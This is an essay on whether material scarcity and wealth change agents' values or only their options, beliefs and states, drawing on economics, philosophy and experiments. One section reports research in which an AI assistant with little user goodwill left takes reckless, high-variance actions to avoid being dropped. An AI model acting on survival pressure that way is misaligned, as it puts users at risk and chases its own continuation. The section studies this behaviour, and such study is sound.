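# Do Material Circumstances Change What Agents Value? Scarcity, Wealth and the Formation of Values

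## What it means for circumstances to change values

People who are hungry, threatened or short of choices often treat other people and their own survival differently from people who are rich and safe. Philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about why. Some think scarcity and wealth shape what people care about. Others think people care about much the same things everywhere, and that scarcity and wealth only change what they must give up to act on them. The same question now arises for AI agents (AI systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal), because they too can run short of resources or face shutdown.

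A value, which economists usually call a preference, is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes over others, and it helps explain an agent's choices across many situations. An agent's material circumstances are its resources, its security, and the options these give it.

A starving person steals a loaf of bread that she would not steal if she were fed. Her behaviour has clearly changed with her circumstances, but it is much less clear whether her values have changed, because the theft has at least four possible explanations.

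### Four explanations of one theft

She may simply face different options. An agent's option set consists of the actions open to them, what each requires, and its likely results. If she leaves the loaf on the counter when she is fed, she has supper at home, but if she leaves it when she is starving, she may die. Someone who disliked theft and wanted to live just as much on both days would leave the bread when fed and take it when starving.

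She may hold different beliefs. Suppose the baker sometimes gives bread to people who ask. She counts going without food as a loss of 50 and stealing as a loss of 10. If she puts the chance of a gift at 90 per cent, asking has an expected loss of 5, so she asks. If she has learned from hard experience to put it at 50 per cent, asking has an expected loss of 25, so she steals, even though her values are the same in both cases.

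A hungry person may choose differently from a fed one because she is in a different present state. Suppose she knows a meal is an hour away. Her prospects are then close to a fed person's, but hunger makes bread seem so important that she takes it anyway. After supper she would not take it. This is a state-dependent preference, which varies with the agent's present situation and reverts when the situation does.

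Or her values may have changed. After months of hunger she cares less about other people's property, and she still cares less about it when food is plentiful. Economists call such a preference endogenous, meaning that the agent's circumstances caused it and that she keeps it in other situations.

Standard decision theory gives a compact way to hold these apart. An agent picks, from her option set A, the action a that makes the following sum largest:

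Σ p(s) × u(c(a, s), h)

Here s is a way the world might be, p(s) is the probability she gives to it, c(a, s) is the result of action a in that world, h is her present condition, such as hunger, and u measures how much she favours the result in that condition. Starvation can change her options (A or c), her beliefs (p), her state (h) or her values (the function u itself). A change in any one of these can produce the same theft, so an onlooker who sees only the action can't tell which one changed.

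To predict whether feeding her will end the stealing, we need to know its cause. If the cause was her options or her state, the stealing should end at once. If it was her beliefs, she may also need evidence that the food will keep coming. If her values have changed, she may keep stealing even then.

### Bowles's criterion

In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) gave a useful rule for telling changed values from changed behaviour. He defined preferences as reasons for behaviour, meaning attributes of a person that, along with her beliefs and capacities, account for what she does in a given situation. Bowles (2005) clarified that beliefs and capacities are not preferences. In his example, a man's dislike of pain explains why he swallows a white tablet only if he also believes that it is aspirin and that aspirin works.

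This broad definition covers tastes, moral commitments, habits, addictions and the way a person construes her situation, some of which are too fleeting or too narrow to count as values in the ordinary sense. But Bowles brought preferences closer to values by adding that, to explain anything, they must persist enough to account for behaviour over time and across situations. By his criterion, an institution that only rewards or punishes people changes what they do while they are inside it, but if it has changed their preferences, those preferences will help explain their choices in situations unlike the ones that produced them. If famine has changed the thief's values, the change should show when she finds a stranger's wallet in a year of good harvests.

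Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, used an everyday example to distinguish state-dependent from endogenous preferences. Both authors lived in Italy and ate far more pasta there than in their countries of origin. They may have been following local custom, or they may have come to like pasta. If they went back to arepas and potatoes once they were home in Bogotá or Santa Fe, their taste for pasta was state-dependent, but if they kept eating pasta, their preferences had changed.

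They also put the reversible kind into a formula. A citizen decides how much to contribute to a public project, and the government may pay her a subsidy s for each unit she gives. Apart from the money, she attaches a value v to each unit:

v = λ₀ (1 + 1{s>0} λc + s λm)

λ₀ is the value she attaches to giving when nobody pays her. The indicator 1{s>0} equals one if there is any subsidy and zero if there is none, so λc captures the effect of being paid at all, and λm the effect of each further unit of payment. If λc and λm are negative, payment weakens her public spirit. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated from an experiment with 192 German students that the mere presence of a bonus eliminated 21 per cent of what the students gave beyond the selfish amount. But when s returns to zero, v returns to λ₀, so the payment has had no lasting effect on the citizen. In their account, endogenous change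 instead affects how people learn their preferences, typically in youth, and its effects can last for decades or a lifetime.

### Three tests and how they mislead

The bread case suggests three things to check, and each of them can give the wrong answer.

One test is to offer people in different circumstances identical options and see whether they choose differently. If they do, a difference in options cannot be the explanation. But options are rarely identical. A rich volunteer and a poor one may both be offered fifty dollars, but if the poor one has an unpaid bill, the money buys a different result. Even when the options match, a trivial cause may change what people choose. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment in which people could cheat on a test for money. Fewer than a quarter cheated in a brightly lit room, and more than half in a slightly dimmer one, though the dimmer light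 did nothing to hide them. The experimenters attributed the difference to a sense of anonymity. It would be implausible to conclude that the lighting had changed people's values. Bowles thought that a choice made under the influence of a market setting might later become a habit that outlived the setting, but he wrote in 1998 that he knew of no evidence that this happens.

The carry-over test applies Bowles's criterion directly by looking for the changed pattern of choice in situations unlike those that produced it. Bowles cites a 1965 experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks, then measured their attitudes to apparently unrelated matters such as family and way of life. The tasks shifted a wide range of attitudes in under four hours, although none of these matters had been mentioned. But a shift within a single session could still be a passing state,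 and Breer and Locke themselves described what had changed as a mixture of "beliefs, values, and preferences". The test can also miss a real change in preferences, such as an acquired taste for pasta, which affects almost no choices except what to eat.

Another test is persistence, which checks whether the new behaviour stays when the old circumstances return. This is good at catching passing states, and it was the purpose of the trip back to Bogotá. But behaviour can persist without a change in values, because circumstances seldom go all the way back. A family that has recovered its income after a bad year may still have the debts, the damaged health and the lost friends. Someone home from Italy may keep eating pasta because she has learned to cook it, which is a new capacity and not a new taste. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat behaviour that outlasts an incentive only as evidence consistent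 with changed preferences, and they warn that other explanations are usually available. The test can also miss a real change in values. If hardship can form values, so can recovery, and a value that fades over ten good years may have been real during the bad ones.

Changes in belief are the hardest to distinguish from changes in values, because they can pass all three tests. Suppose a woman lived through a famine as a girl and has been comfortable for the forty years since. She hoards tinned food, lends nothing and expects the worst of strangers. Offered the same choices as her neighbours, she chooses differently, at work and in the family as well as over food, and she has done so for four decades. Yet she may care about strangers as much as her neighbours do, and differ only in believing that the world is dangerous, that food runs out and that borrowers do not repay. Such a belief can persist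 even if it is false, because someone who never lends does not find out that most borrowers would repay her.

| What hardship changed | Different choice from identical options? | Carries over to unrelated situations? | Persists when circumstances return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | No | No | No |
| Present state | Yes, while the state lasts | Sometimes | No |
| Beliefs | Yes | Yes, if the belief is a general one | Yes, until something corrects it |
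| Values | Yes | Usually | Yes, often for years |

To separate the last two rows, a researcher has to account for the woman's beliefs. He can ask her how many borrowers in ten she expects to repay, and compare her with neighbours who give the same answer. He can give her a choice in which danger makes no difference, such as dividing money between two strangers she will never meet. Or he can try to correct the belief and see whether her preference changes. *Preference Change*, by the philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli, explains the reasoning behind this last method. It calls a preference derived if it rests on a deeper preference together with a belief, and fundamental if it rests on no other preference. A person indifferent between two lottery tickets will want the left-hand one as soon as she learns that it has won. That preference is derived, and it disappears if she learns that the news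 was false. A fundamental preference does not depend on a belief in this way.

The two kinds of change can happen together. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a sociable person who reads a letter announcing a loved one's death and loses all taste for company. The news changed him without giving him a reason to dislike parties. So showing that people learned something about the world from a famine does not rule out that the famine also changed what they want from it.

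### Hobbes, Hume and Marx

The question is much older than the terms now used to discuss it. To work out how one person could come to rule over another, Thomas Hobbes asked his readers in 1651 to consider men "as if but even now sprung out of the earth", like mushrooms, full-grown and with no ties to one another. Bowles used the image instead to illustrate economists' habit of taking individuals as they are without asking how they came to want what they want. Men who spring up full-grown have no childhood or history in which their circumstances could have shaped them.

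David Hume discussed a case close to that of the stolen loaf in *Of Justice*, part of his 1751 enquiry into morals. He claimed that justice, by which he meant chiefly respect for property, makes sense only between two extremes. If nature supplied everyone with more than they could use, nobody would bother to call anything theirs. If a society were so short of necessities that most of its people would die whatever they did, the rules of property would give way to "the stronger motives of necessity and self-preservation". Hume asked whether it is a crime to grab whatever will keep one afloat after a shipwreck, and whether anyone would blame starving people for sharing out bread by force. He thought ordinary life needs property because it lies between these extremes.

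Hume's account is mostly about how circumstances change the usefulness of a rule, not about how scarcity changes values. He varies the circumstances and human feeling separately. In one example, goods become abundant and property loses its point. In another, people's needs stay the same, but property again loses its point because each person comes to care as much about everyone else as about himself. Hume also describes a virtuous man who falls among ruffians and takes whatever sword he can reach, whoever owns it, because restraint no longer protects him or anyone else. Hume does not suggest that the man has become less virtuous. These examples are therefore closer to the first of the four explanations than to the last.

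Karl Marx made the bolder claim, in the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, that the way a society produces its material life conditions its social, political and intellectual life, and that it is people's "social existence that determines their consciousness". If so, the mushroom men are impossible, because social life has already shaped every consciousness. Marx also warned against judging an age by its own ideas, just as one does not judge an individual by what he thinks of himself, and the warning applies to any study that relies on asking people what they value. But "consciousness" covers both beliefs and values, so his thesis would hold even if material life changed only beliefs. Bowles complained that most writers on the cultural effects of economic life matched economic structures to values without explaining how the structures produced the values.

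Economists have mostly sided with Hobbes. Fehr and Hoff write in *Tastes, Castes, and Culture* that economists have traditionally treated preferences as given and explained changes in behaviour only by changes in which alternatives are feasible. They think economists are wrong to oppose explaining behaviour by changed preferences, because the psychology of preferences leaves them open to direct social influence.

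## How fixed values can produce changed attitudes to harm and survival

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. On their view, an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes, however well hidden, and never conclude that people's tastes have changed.

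To find the hidden prices, Stigler and Becker redescribed what people want. In their theory, a household mainly wants things it makes from goods, time and skill, such as the enjoyment of music, and wants few market goods for their own sake. Each of these home-made things has a shadow price, which is the household's cost of producing a little more of it. Shadow prices differ between people who face the same market prices, and they change as people learn.

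Someone who hears a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker argued that her taste stays the same, but listening builds what they called consumption capital, a skill at appreciating music that makes each hour of it more enjoyable. They explained custom in the same way. An old person who keeps to old ways in a new economy may have the same preferences as a young person who adapts, but her knowledge suits the old conditions and she has fewer years left to benefit from learning anything else.

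Skills of this kind can let behaviour pass the persistence test without any change in values, as learning to cook pasta could. A woman who stole bread in a famine may keep stealing after the harvests recover because she has learned which shopkeepers doze and who buys stolen goods. This knowledge makes theft easier for her, just as experience makes music easier for the concert-goer to enjoy.

Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove their thesis directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. They also admitted that they had not considered whether tastes differ systematically with wealth, or gone into the literature on attitudes to risk, though they dismissed differences in taste as "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down". Their paper therefore offers a method but no finding about rich and poor. Other researchers have since built models that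 apply a similar method to survival and theft.

### The price of staying alive

Let c be a person's consumption, and let u(c) measure how good her life is at that level, by her own lights, with death counting as zero. If she has a chance p of surviving the year, her expected utility is p × u(c). A small improvement Δp in her chances is worth Δp × u(c) to her. Paying Δc for it costs her p × u′(c) × Δc, where u′(c) is her marginal utility, the amount she gains from one more unit of consumption. The most she will pay is the sum that makes the two equal. When p is close to 1, this gives

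V = Δc/Δp = u(c)/u′(c)

Economists use "the value of life", V, to mean the rate at which a person trades consumption for survival. She will therefore pay about V/1000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

Suppose that u(c) = 5 − 1/c. Then u′(c) = 1/c², and V = 5c² − c.

| Consumption c | Utility u(c) | Marginal utility u′(c) | Value of life V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 18 |
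| 3 | 4.67 | 0.11 | 42 |

Doubling her consumption from 1 to 2 raises V from 4 to 18, although her utility rises by only an eighth. Most of the increase in V comes from the fall in marginal utility to a quarter of its earlier level, which means that giving up a little consumption for safety now lowers her utility much less. Suppose she is offered a job that pays an extra 0.01 and adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. At a consumption of 1 she takes the job, because she needs only about 0.004 to accept the risk, but at 2 she needs about 0.018 and turns it down. Her utility function u is the same in both cases, though a neighbour might think that becoming richer had made her value life more.

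The strength of this effect depends on the shape of u. If u(c) were 2√c, V would be 2c, so her value of life would rise only in proportion to her consumption. The constant 5 also matters because it sets how much better life is than death, whereas in most economic problems adding a constant to utility changes no choices. It also limits the example, because the formula makes life worse than death when consumption is below 0.2, and few people would accept that as a description of the very poor.

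*The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) uses a more general version of this function to explain why health care's share of American resources rose from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000. As people grow richer, a third car adds little to their lives, while an extra year of life adds a whole year of utility. In Hall and Jones's projections, the best share to spend on health typically passes 30 per cent by the middle of this century. They assumed constant preferences, so their model shows that the trend could occur without a change in values, but not that values stayed the same.

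It is hard to tell from what people pay for safety whether their utility function has changed, because the results depend heavily on the interest rate assumed. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) infers living standards from the value of life, rather than the other way round. It calculates that lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas conventional calculations with a stable utility function imply that it roughly doubled. But if the right interest rate is four percentage points higher than the one the paper uses, the same method implies that lifetime utility fell by more than half.

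Charles Jones has also applied the idea to dangerous technologies. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) pointed out that under standard preferences the value of life may rise faster than consumption, and a rich society may then do best to grow much more slowly than it could. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked when a society should stop developing AI if AI speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. In the simple model he presented at the Markus Academy (2023), a series of talks at Princeton, a planner chooses how many years to use AI, and longer use raises both consumption and the chance of extinction.

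The table above shows how such a planner could change course. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and a 1 per cent risk of extinction. At a consumption of 1, the gain is 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, so the planner goes ahead. At a consumption of 3, the gain is 0.3 and the expected loss is 0.42, so the planner stops. The rich society looks more cautious than the poor one, although both maximise the same thing.

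### Helping and harming at constant concern

Marginal utility also affects how people treat one another. Suppose that a woman can help a stranger at a cost of k units of her own consumption, and let a be the value she places on the stranger's relief. For a small cost, she helps when

a > k × u′(c)

With the same utility function, a = 0.05 and k = 0.1, helping would lower her utility from consumption by 0.1 when she consumes 1, so she walks past. When she consumes 2, the loss would be only 0.025, so she stops to help. Her concern for the stranger is 0.05 in both cases. Similarly, if she could gain k by hurting someone, and a now measures how much she minds doing it, she holds back only when a exceeds k × u′(c). A poor person may therefore do a harm that a rich person refuses to do, even if both mind it equally.

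Under this rule, wealth less clearly makes people more willing to help when they give time instead of money. An hour of a rich person's time usually earns more, and if wages rise in step with consumption, the utility given up by helping for an hour is proportional to c × u′(c). With u(c) = 5 − 1/c, this still falls as a person gets richer. With u(c) = 2√c it rises, so growing wealth would make her less willing to give up an afternoon. A study comparing the generosity of rich and poor needs to allow for how much utility each gives up. The researchers who put misdelivered envelopes of money through the doors of rich and poor households faced the same difficulty.

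### The desperation threshold

So far a little more money has always made a little difference, but some needs have a threshold. Biologists studying risk-sensitive foraging, or how animals should choose between steady and uncertain sources of food, have modelled a small bird in winter that must eat enough by dusk to survive the night. According to *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025), a bird in this model should avoid risk if it is just on course to survive, because a bad hour could kill it. If it is falling short, it should gamble, because steady feeding will not save it. The bird is trying to survive the night in both cases, so it can start gambling without acquiring a liking for risk.

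In *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, De Courson and Nettle (2021) applied this reasoning to theft. They used the term "desperation threshold" for the level of resources below which it is disastrous to fall. Suppose a man needs 10 units by nightfall to survive and has time for one action. Work adds 1 unit. Theft has a 0.4 chance of adding 5 units and a 0.6 chance of losing him 6, an average loss of 1.6.

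If he has 8 units, work brings him to 9 and he dies, while theft gives him a 40 per cent chance of reaching 13 and surviving. He steals unless he would rather die than steal. If he has 15 units, he works, because work brings him safely to 16 while theft carries a 60 per cent chance of dropping him to 9. He may dislike stealing equally in both cases. Being poorer doesn't always make him more likely to steal, either. At 9 units, a day's work brings him to 10, which is enough to survive, and at 4 units even a successful theft brings him only to 9, which is too little.

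The example also shows why harsh punishment may fail to deter him. If the loss rises from 6 units to 60, his choice at 8 units stays the same, because he would already die if he worked or if the theft failed. De Courson and Nettle found a similar result in their full model, where agents act repeatedly and incur a fixed penalty whenever they are below the threshold. The agents can work alone, cooperate in groups for a profit, or exploit a group that is cooperating. With the standard settings, exploitation has a two-thirds chance of gaining 5 units and a one-third chance of losing 10, for an average of zero. Agents near or below the threshold did best by exploiting others, and doubling the loss to 20 barely changed this.

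Scarcity in that model also changes how people who are not poor treat others. De Courson and Nettle simulated populations of 500 agents with the same average wealth. When wealth was fairly equal, few agents stole, the rest learned to trust one another, and cooperation eventually lifted almost everybody out of desperation. When wealth was somewhat less equal, enough agents stole at the start to destroy trust. The better-off then stopped cooperating and worked alone, although only their beliefs about strangers had changed.

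Wealth does not always restrain agents in the model. When De Courson and Nettle made punishment so light or so rare that theft was profitable on average, stealing was the best choice for desperate agents and for comfortably rich ones, who could absorb a fine. Agents with just enough to live on did better not to steal, because they could not risk a fine.

*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) reports four online experiments that tested whether people respond to such a threshold. The participants, 1,000 British and American adults, played for points they could exchange for money. In the third experiment, some players lost 20 cents for every round they spent below 200 points, while others in the same games faced no such penalty. Being below 200 multiplied the odds of stealing by about 3.3 for players with the penalty and made no difference for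 the others. This is good evidence that a threshold alone can make people steal, because the players below 200 had the same points and the same possible moves whether or not they faced the penalty. Radkani and colleagues also expected harsher punishment to deter players less when there was a threshold, but they found no sign of this.

Evidence from ordinary life is more mixed. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle asked 472 adults in France and Britain, once a month for up to a year, to choose between a 50 per cent chance of €800 and various certain sums. They looked at the 5 per cent of answers that came from people who felt most at risk of losing their home, their job or everything they had. In 12 per cent of those answers, the person chose the gamble over a certain sum larger than its average payoff, compared with 6 per cent of all answers. But in 24 per cent, the person refused every gamble,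 compared with 17 per cent overall. A threshold would explain why both extremes were more common among people under strain, since some would be just above it and others below. However, the researchers did not clearly find the predicted pattern when they measured resources by income and unavoidable costs. They acknowledge that something else might make people panic, and so make them both gamble and feel poor. De Courson and Nettle had not claimed that such thresholds are widespread.

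### AI agents that can run out of resources

An AI agent is under survival pressure when its continued operation depends on gaining resources or meeting a target. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied this with a survival bandit, a mathematical problem in which an agent repeatedly picks among actions with uncertain rewards and must stop for good if its budget runs out. The reward R that it attaches to each outcome never changes. With a budget b, the value of an action a is

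q(b, a) = E[max(−b, R)] + expected future reward if the agent survives

The first part encourages gambling, because an agent with a budget of 10 cannot lose more than 10. The second part encourages caution, because an agent that has stopped collects nothing more. The agent values survival only as a means of earning later rewards.

In the main example, the budget is a user's remaining goodwill towards an AI assistant, and the user leaves when that goodwill runs out. The assistant can give three kinds of answer.

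| Answer | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

When the assistant has little goodwill and one round left, it gives the very detailed answer, because it will never bear most of the possible loss of 100. When it has little goodwill but a long conversation ahead, it takes the safe option of asking for more detail, to build trust. When it has plenty of goodwill, it gives the moderate answer, which is best on average. A user who saw all three situations might call the assistant reckless, then timid, then sensible, even though its reward function never changed.

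A designer cannot stop the recklessness by lowering the reward from −100 to −1,000, since a cornered assistant stands to lose only 10 in either case. Harsher penalties fail to deter the desperate thief for much the same reason. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to make a safe action more rewarding instead, and that this can rule out the bad outcome only if some available action never leads to it.

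They also tried a small game on five language models released in 2024 and 2025. The player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal chance, and the game ends if the money runs out. Starting with silver is better over ten rounds, but over three rounds the golden coin is a slightly better start, with an expected final budget of $6.88 against $6.50 for silver. The three models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose correctly in both games when they had time to think. When the researchers told them to answer fast, they picked silver in the three-round game too. The two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, picked silver in both games even though the prompt set no time limit.

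This demonstration used only a handful of answers, and the prompt told every model to maximise its expected returns, so it does not show which goals the models would have pursued without that instruction. It does show that the same stated goal can lead an AI system to gamble or to play safe depending on how long the game lasts, and that its choice may also depend on how well it can calculate. The theory is also simplified. It assumes a single resource, known odds and an agent that never miscalculates and is indifferent to risk in itself, unlike the risk-averse AI systems that some researchers propose to build.

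### What fixed values cannot explain

In these models, fixed values can produce new behaviour, so anyone who infers new values from such behaviour needs more evidence than the observation that poor people steal more or that rich people take fewer risks with their lives.

But the same models make testable predictions. The thief with a threshold should go back to work as soon as he has 15 units, and the assistant should stop gambling once its user is happy. If the thief keeps stealing when he is secure, knows the odds and has nothing special to gain, the model is wrong about him, and something it holds fixed must have changed.

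Beliefs and skills may explain a changed attitude to harm without a change in values, and so may other people's behaviour. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* (2023) adds to the desperation threshold model the assumption that violence makes a person look tough, which protects him from exploitation. A man in a rough district may then have good reason to stay violent after he has escaped poverty, because his neighbours are still dangerous. If he moved to a peaceful town and came to believe it was peaceful, his behaviour there would help to show whether that was his reason.

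A follower of Stigler and Becker could still explain whatever was left over as capital. If a hungry childhood has left a woman less moved by other people's distress, he could say that she lacks the skill of sympathy, so sympathy takes her more effort to produce. But a lasting loss of sympathy is an endogenous preference by Bowles's criterion, even if we call it a lack of capital. Stigler and Becker noted that one could also describe their music lover as getting more marginal utility from an hour of listening. The two descriptions make different predictions only if the capital is something definite, such as a skill useful for one kind of task. Knowing how to steal bread might explain why a woman goes on stealing it, but not why she also became less fair when dividing money between two strangers.

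## How circumstances can form values

If famine did make that woman less fair, some process must have led from her hunger to her sense of fairness. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles drew on psychology, anthropology and experimental economics to describe five ways in which economic institutions might shape what people want: framing, payment, the spread of norms, the tasks people do and how they raise children. He wrote more about markets, firms and schools than about hunger, but these institutions determine much of a person's material circumstances, including how she earns a living and whom she must deal with to do so.

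Bowles admitted that little of his evidence would convince "a confirmed skeptic", although he thought most of the five effects plausible. Some of the evidence fits a change of state or belief better than a change of values.

### Framing, payment and norms

Circumstances act fastest through framing. In a market setting, people infer that they may look after themselves, so they choose more selfishly among the same options. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues showed this in 1994 with two games in which one player proposes how to split $10. In the dictator game the other player has to accept, while in the ultimatum game she can refuse and leave both with nothing. When the experimenters called the game an exchange and let people earn the proposer's role by doing well on a trivia quiz, proposers offered significantly less in both games.

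Bowles concluded that markets bring out selfish responses people already have, without making their underlying values more selfish. An example he took from Rwanda supports this. Catherine André and Jean-Philippe Platteau found that landowners had a customary duty to share inherited land with relatives who had too little, but that the duty did not apply to land they had bought. The same farmer may own both kinds of land, so buying a plot has presumably not changed how much he cares about his relatives.

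A competitive setting can also change what people believe about one another. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Motivated Social Perceptions*, Hagenbach and Kranton (2023) describe an experiment in which people learned about their counterparts' traits and then worked for bonus pay. Those who competed with their counterparts reported sharing fewer traits with them than those who cooperated did, even though everyone could earn money for an accurate answer. Someone who treats a rival harshly may therefore care about strangers as much as before, but see the rival as more of a stranger than he is.

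Payment can weaken people's liking for an activity. Psychologists who have studied this effect think that people want to feel competent and in control of their actions, and that a reward gives them an outside reason for something they used to do willingly. William Upton tested the idea in 1974 on 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. An offer of money made people with a strong record of giving substantially less likely to give. It seemed to help slightly among people with little motivation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bowles pointed out that close supervision and imposed deadlines have similar effects, so money itself is not the cause. A refusal also does not prove that a donor's values have changed, because she may care about patients as much as ever and dislike appearing to give for cash.

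Norms change more slowly, as some traits spread and others die out. Generosity tends to spread where people deal with each other repeatedly, know how others have behaved before and mostly meet people like themselves, because generous people then benefit more from each other's generosity. Brief dealings between strangers weaken all of these conditions. Bowles's example comes from Florencia Mallon's history of the central highlands of Peru in the early twentieth century. Villagers had to work on roads and irrigation in return for membership of the community and access to its resources. When many left for distant mines, they began to send money instead of doing this work. Richer peasants sold their crops far away and stopped depending on their neighbours, and eventually nobody could enforce the duty. The adults who stopped turning up may only have had better options, but children born later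 had less chance to learn the norm.

Such a decline might reinforce itself. In Bowles's (2011) model in *A cultural-institutional market failure*, people rely more on markets when fewer of their neighbours are honest and generous, because market transactions depend less on people's character. Greater reliance on markets then leaves fewer people honest and generous. The process settles at a point where the society would be richer if it used markets somewhat less, because nobody who chooses a market transaction considers its effect on other people's values. Bowles assumed that markets erode these values, so the model is not evidence that they do.

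### What work teaches

People who find that a way of acting succeeds in one part of life may carry it into others. *Task experience as a source of attitudes* (Breer and Locke, 1965) reported short task experiments based on this idea. The attitudes that shifted ranged from beliefs about how best to organise a work group to abstract values about the individual and society.

For example, someone who solves a series of puzzles faster in a team might conclude that teams are good at puzzles, then that groups generally do better than individuals, and eventually that people owe a great deal to their group. Only the last conclusion is clearly a value. Breer and Locke also saw a difficulty in extending the work from laboratory tasks to jobs. Hackman (1968), in *Toward Understanding the Role of Tasks in Behavioral Research*, quotes their complaint that researchers had no suitable instrument for measuring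 how people's job experiences differ.

Over three decades of research, the sociologist Melvin Kohn and his collaborators surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland. They found that men who used their own judgement at work valued self-direction in their children and in their leisure more than other men did. Because independent-minded men may choose jobs that allow independence, the team also followed people over time and estimated the influence in each direction. They found that personality affected which jobs men held and was also affected by those jobs.

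Evidence on whether work changes political behaviour is less consistent. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs, and found that those whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in politics and leisure. But *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?* (Adman, 2008) used another Swedish panel survey and found no effect of practising civic skills and democratic decision-making at work on political participation. Adman suggested that earlier studies had overestimated the effect because they compared different people at a single time.

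Random assignment avoids that problem. Wu and Paluck (2020), in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority*, studied 1,924 workers in 97 groups at Chinese factories and an American university. Randomly chosen groups held a 20-minute meeting each week for six weeks in which the supervisor stepped aside and the workers discussed problems and goals. The other groups kept their usual meetings. A month later, workers from the participatory groups were less authoritarian, more critical of authority in society at large, and more willing to take part in political and family decisions.

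This is the strongest evidence for any of the five channels, because the experiences were assigned at random and the result passes a version of the carry-over test. The workers may still have learned mainly that speaking up is safe or useful, which is a belief rather than a value. A month is also short for a lasting disposition, and Bowles had written that researchers did not know how long such traits survive outside their original setting.

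Easy circumstances can also keep people from practicing a value. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five play a game in which each player could keep money or contribute it to a common fund. Under the standard rules, a selfish player does best to contribute nothing. Other groups played under special rules that made contributing best for a selfish player too. After eight rounds, everyone played by the standard rules. Among players who had been free to talk before each round, those who had played under the special rules contributed less than those who had not, and they reported thinking less about fairness. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that these players had never needed to appeal to fairness and so had not learned to. If they are right, people in a society where decency is always in their own interest might behave worse than others once it no longer is.

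### From parents to children

Bowles's remaining channel is cultural transmission, in which children acquire values from parents, teachers and other people around them. In 1959, Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and found that how a society got its food predicted fairly well whether it raised children to comply or to assert themselves. Hunter-gatherers tend to stress independence, while more stratified farming societies tend to stress obedience.

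The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier built a model of how parents and society together pass on traits. Suppose that a share q of adults are generous to strangers and the rest are guarded, and that each adult brings up one child. A generous parent passes on generosity directly with probability d₁, and a guarded parent passes on guardedness directly with probability d₂. If the parent fails, the child copies an adult picked at random. A generous parent's child therefore becomes generous with probability d₁ + (1 − d₁)q, and a guarded parent's child with probability (1 − d₂)q. Weighting these by the number of parents of each kind gives the share of generous people in the next generation:

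q′ = q + q(1 − q)(d₁ − d₂)

Parents choose how hard to try. Bisin and Verdier assumed that they care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own preferences, so each kind of parent wants a child of the same kind. Effort is costly, and parents in a minority have more reason to make it, because a child who copies a stranger will probably pick up the other trait. With a simple cost function, in which an effort of d costs d²/2, parents do best to choose

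d₁ = (1 − q)V₁ and d₂ = qV₂

where V₁ is how much a generous parent minds having a guarded child, and V₂ how much a guarded parent minds having a generous one.

Let V₁ and V₂ both be 0.6, and let half the adults be generous. Then d₁ and d₂ are both 0.3, and the share stays at 50 per cent. Now a famine comes. Guarded people get through it more easily, so generous parents mind less if their children turn out guarded, and V₁ falls to 0.2. Their effort d₁ drops to 0.1 while d₂ stays at 0.3, which gives

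q′ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.3) = 0.45

If the famine lasted many generations, the share of generous people would fall towards 25 per cent. If it ended after one generation and V₁ went back to 0.6, the share would recover only to about 46.5 per cent in the next generation, so some of the famine's effect would last for decades after it ended.

The adults in this example all keep their values, but generous parents respond to the new conditions in ways that lead more of their children to grow up guarded. An economist could correctly explain the parents' behaviour by fixed values, but would be wrong to assume that the next generation would have the same values.

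When a parent in the model fails to pass on their values, other adults influence the child, and there is some sign of this influence in real societies. Robert Edgerton compared African tribes that lived mainly by herding with others that lived mainly by farming. Herders valued independence more than farmers did, but farmers in herding tribes valued it almost twice as much as farmers in farming tribes. People's values may therefore depend on their neighbours' circumstances as well as their own.

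### Sour grapes

Poverty might also change what people want by accustoming them to having little. An adaptive preference is one that has changed to fit what a person can get. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated the idea with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasted the fox, who loses interest without choosing to or noticing why, with a Stoic, who deliberately trains himself to want only what he can have. He also contrasted the fox with someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country. Her preference rests on experience, so she should keep it even if she gets a good offer in the city, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

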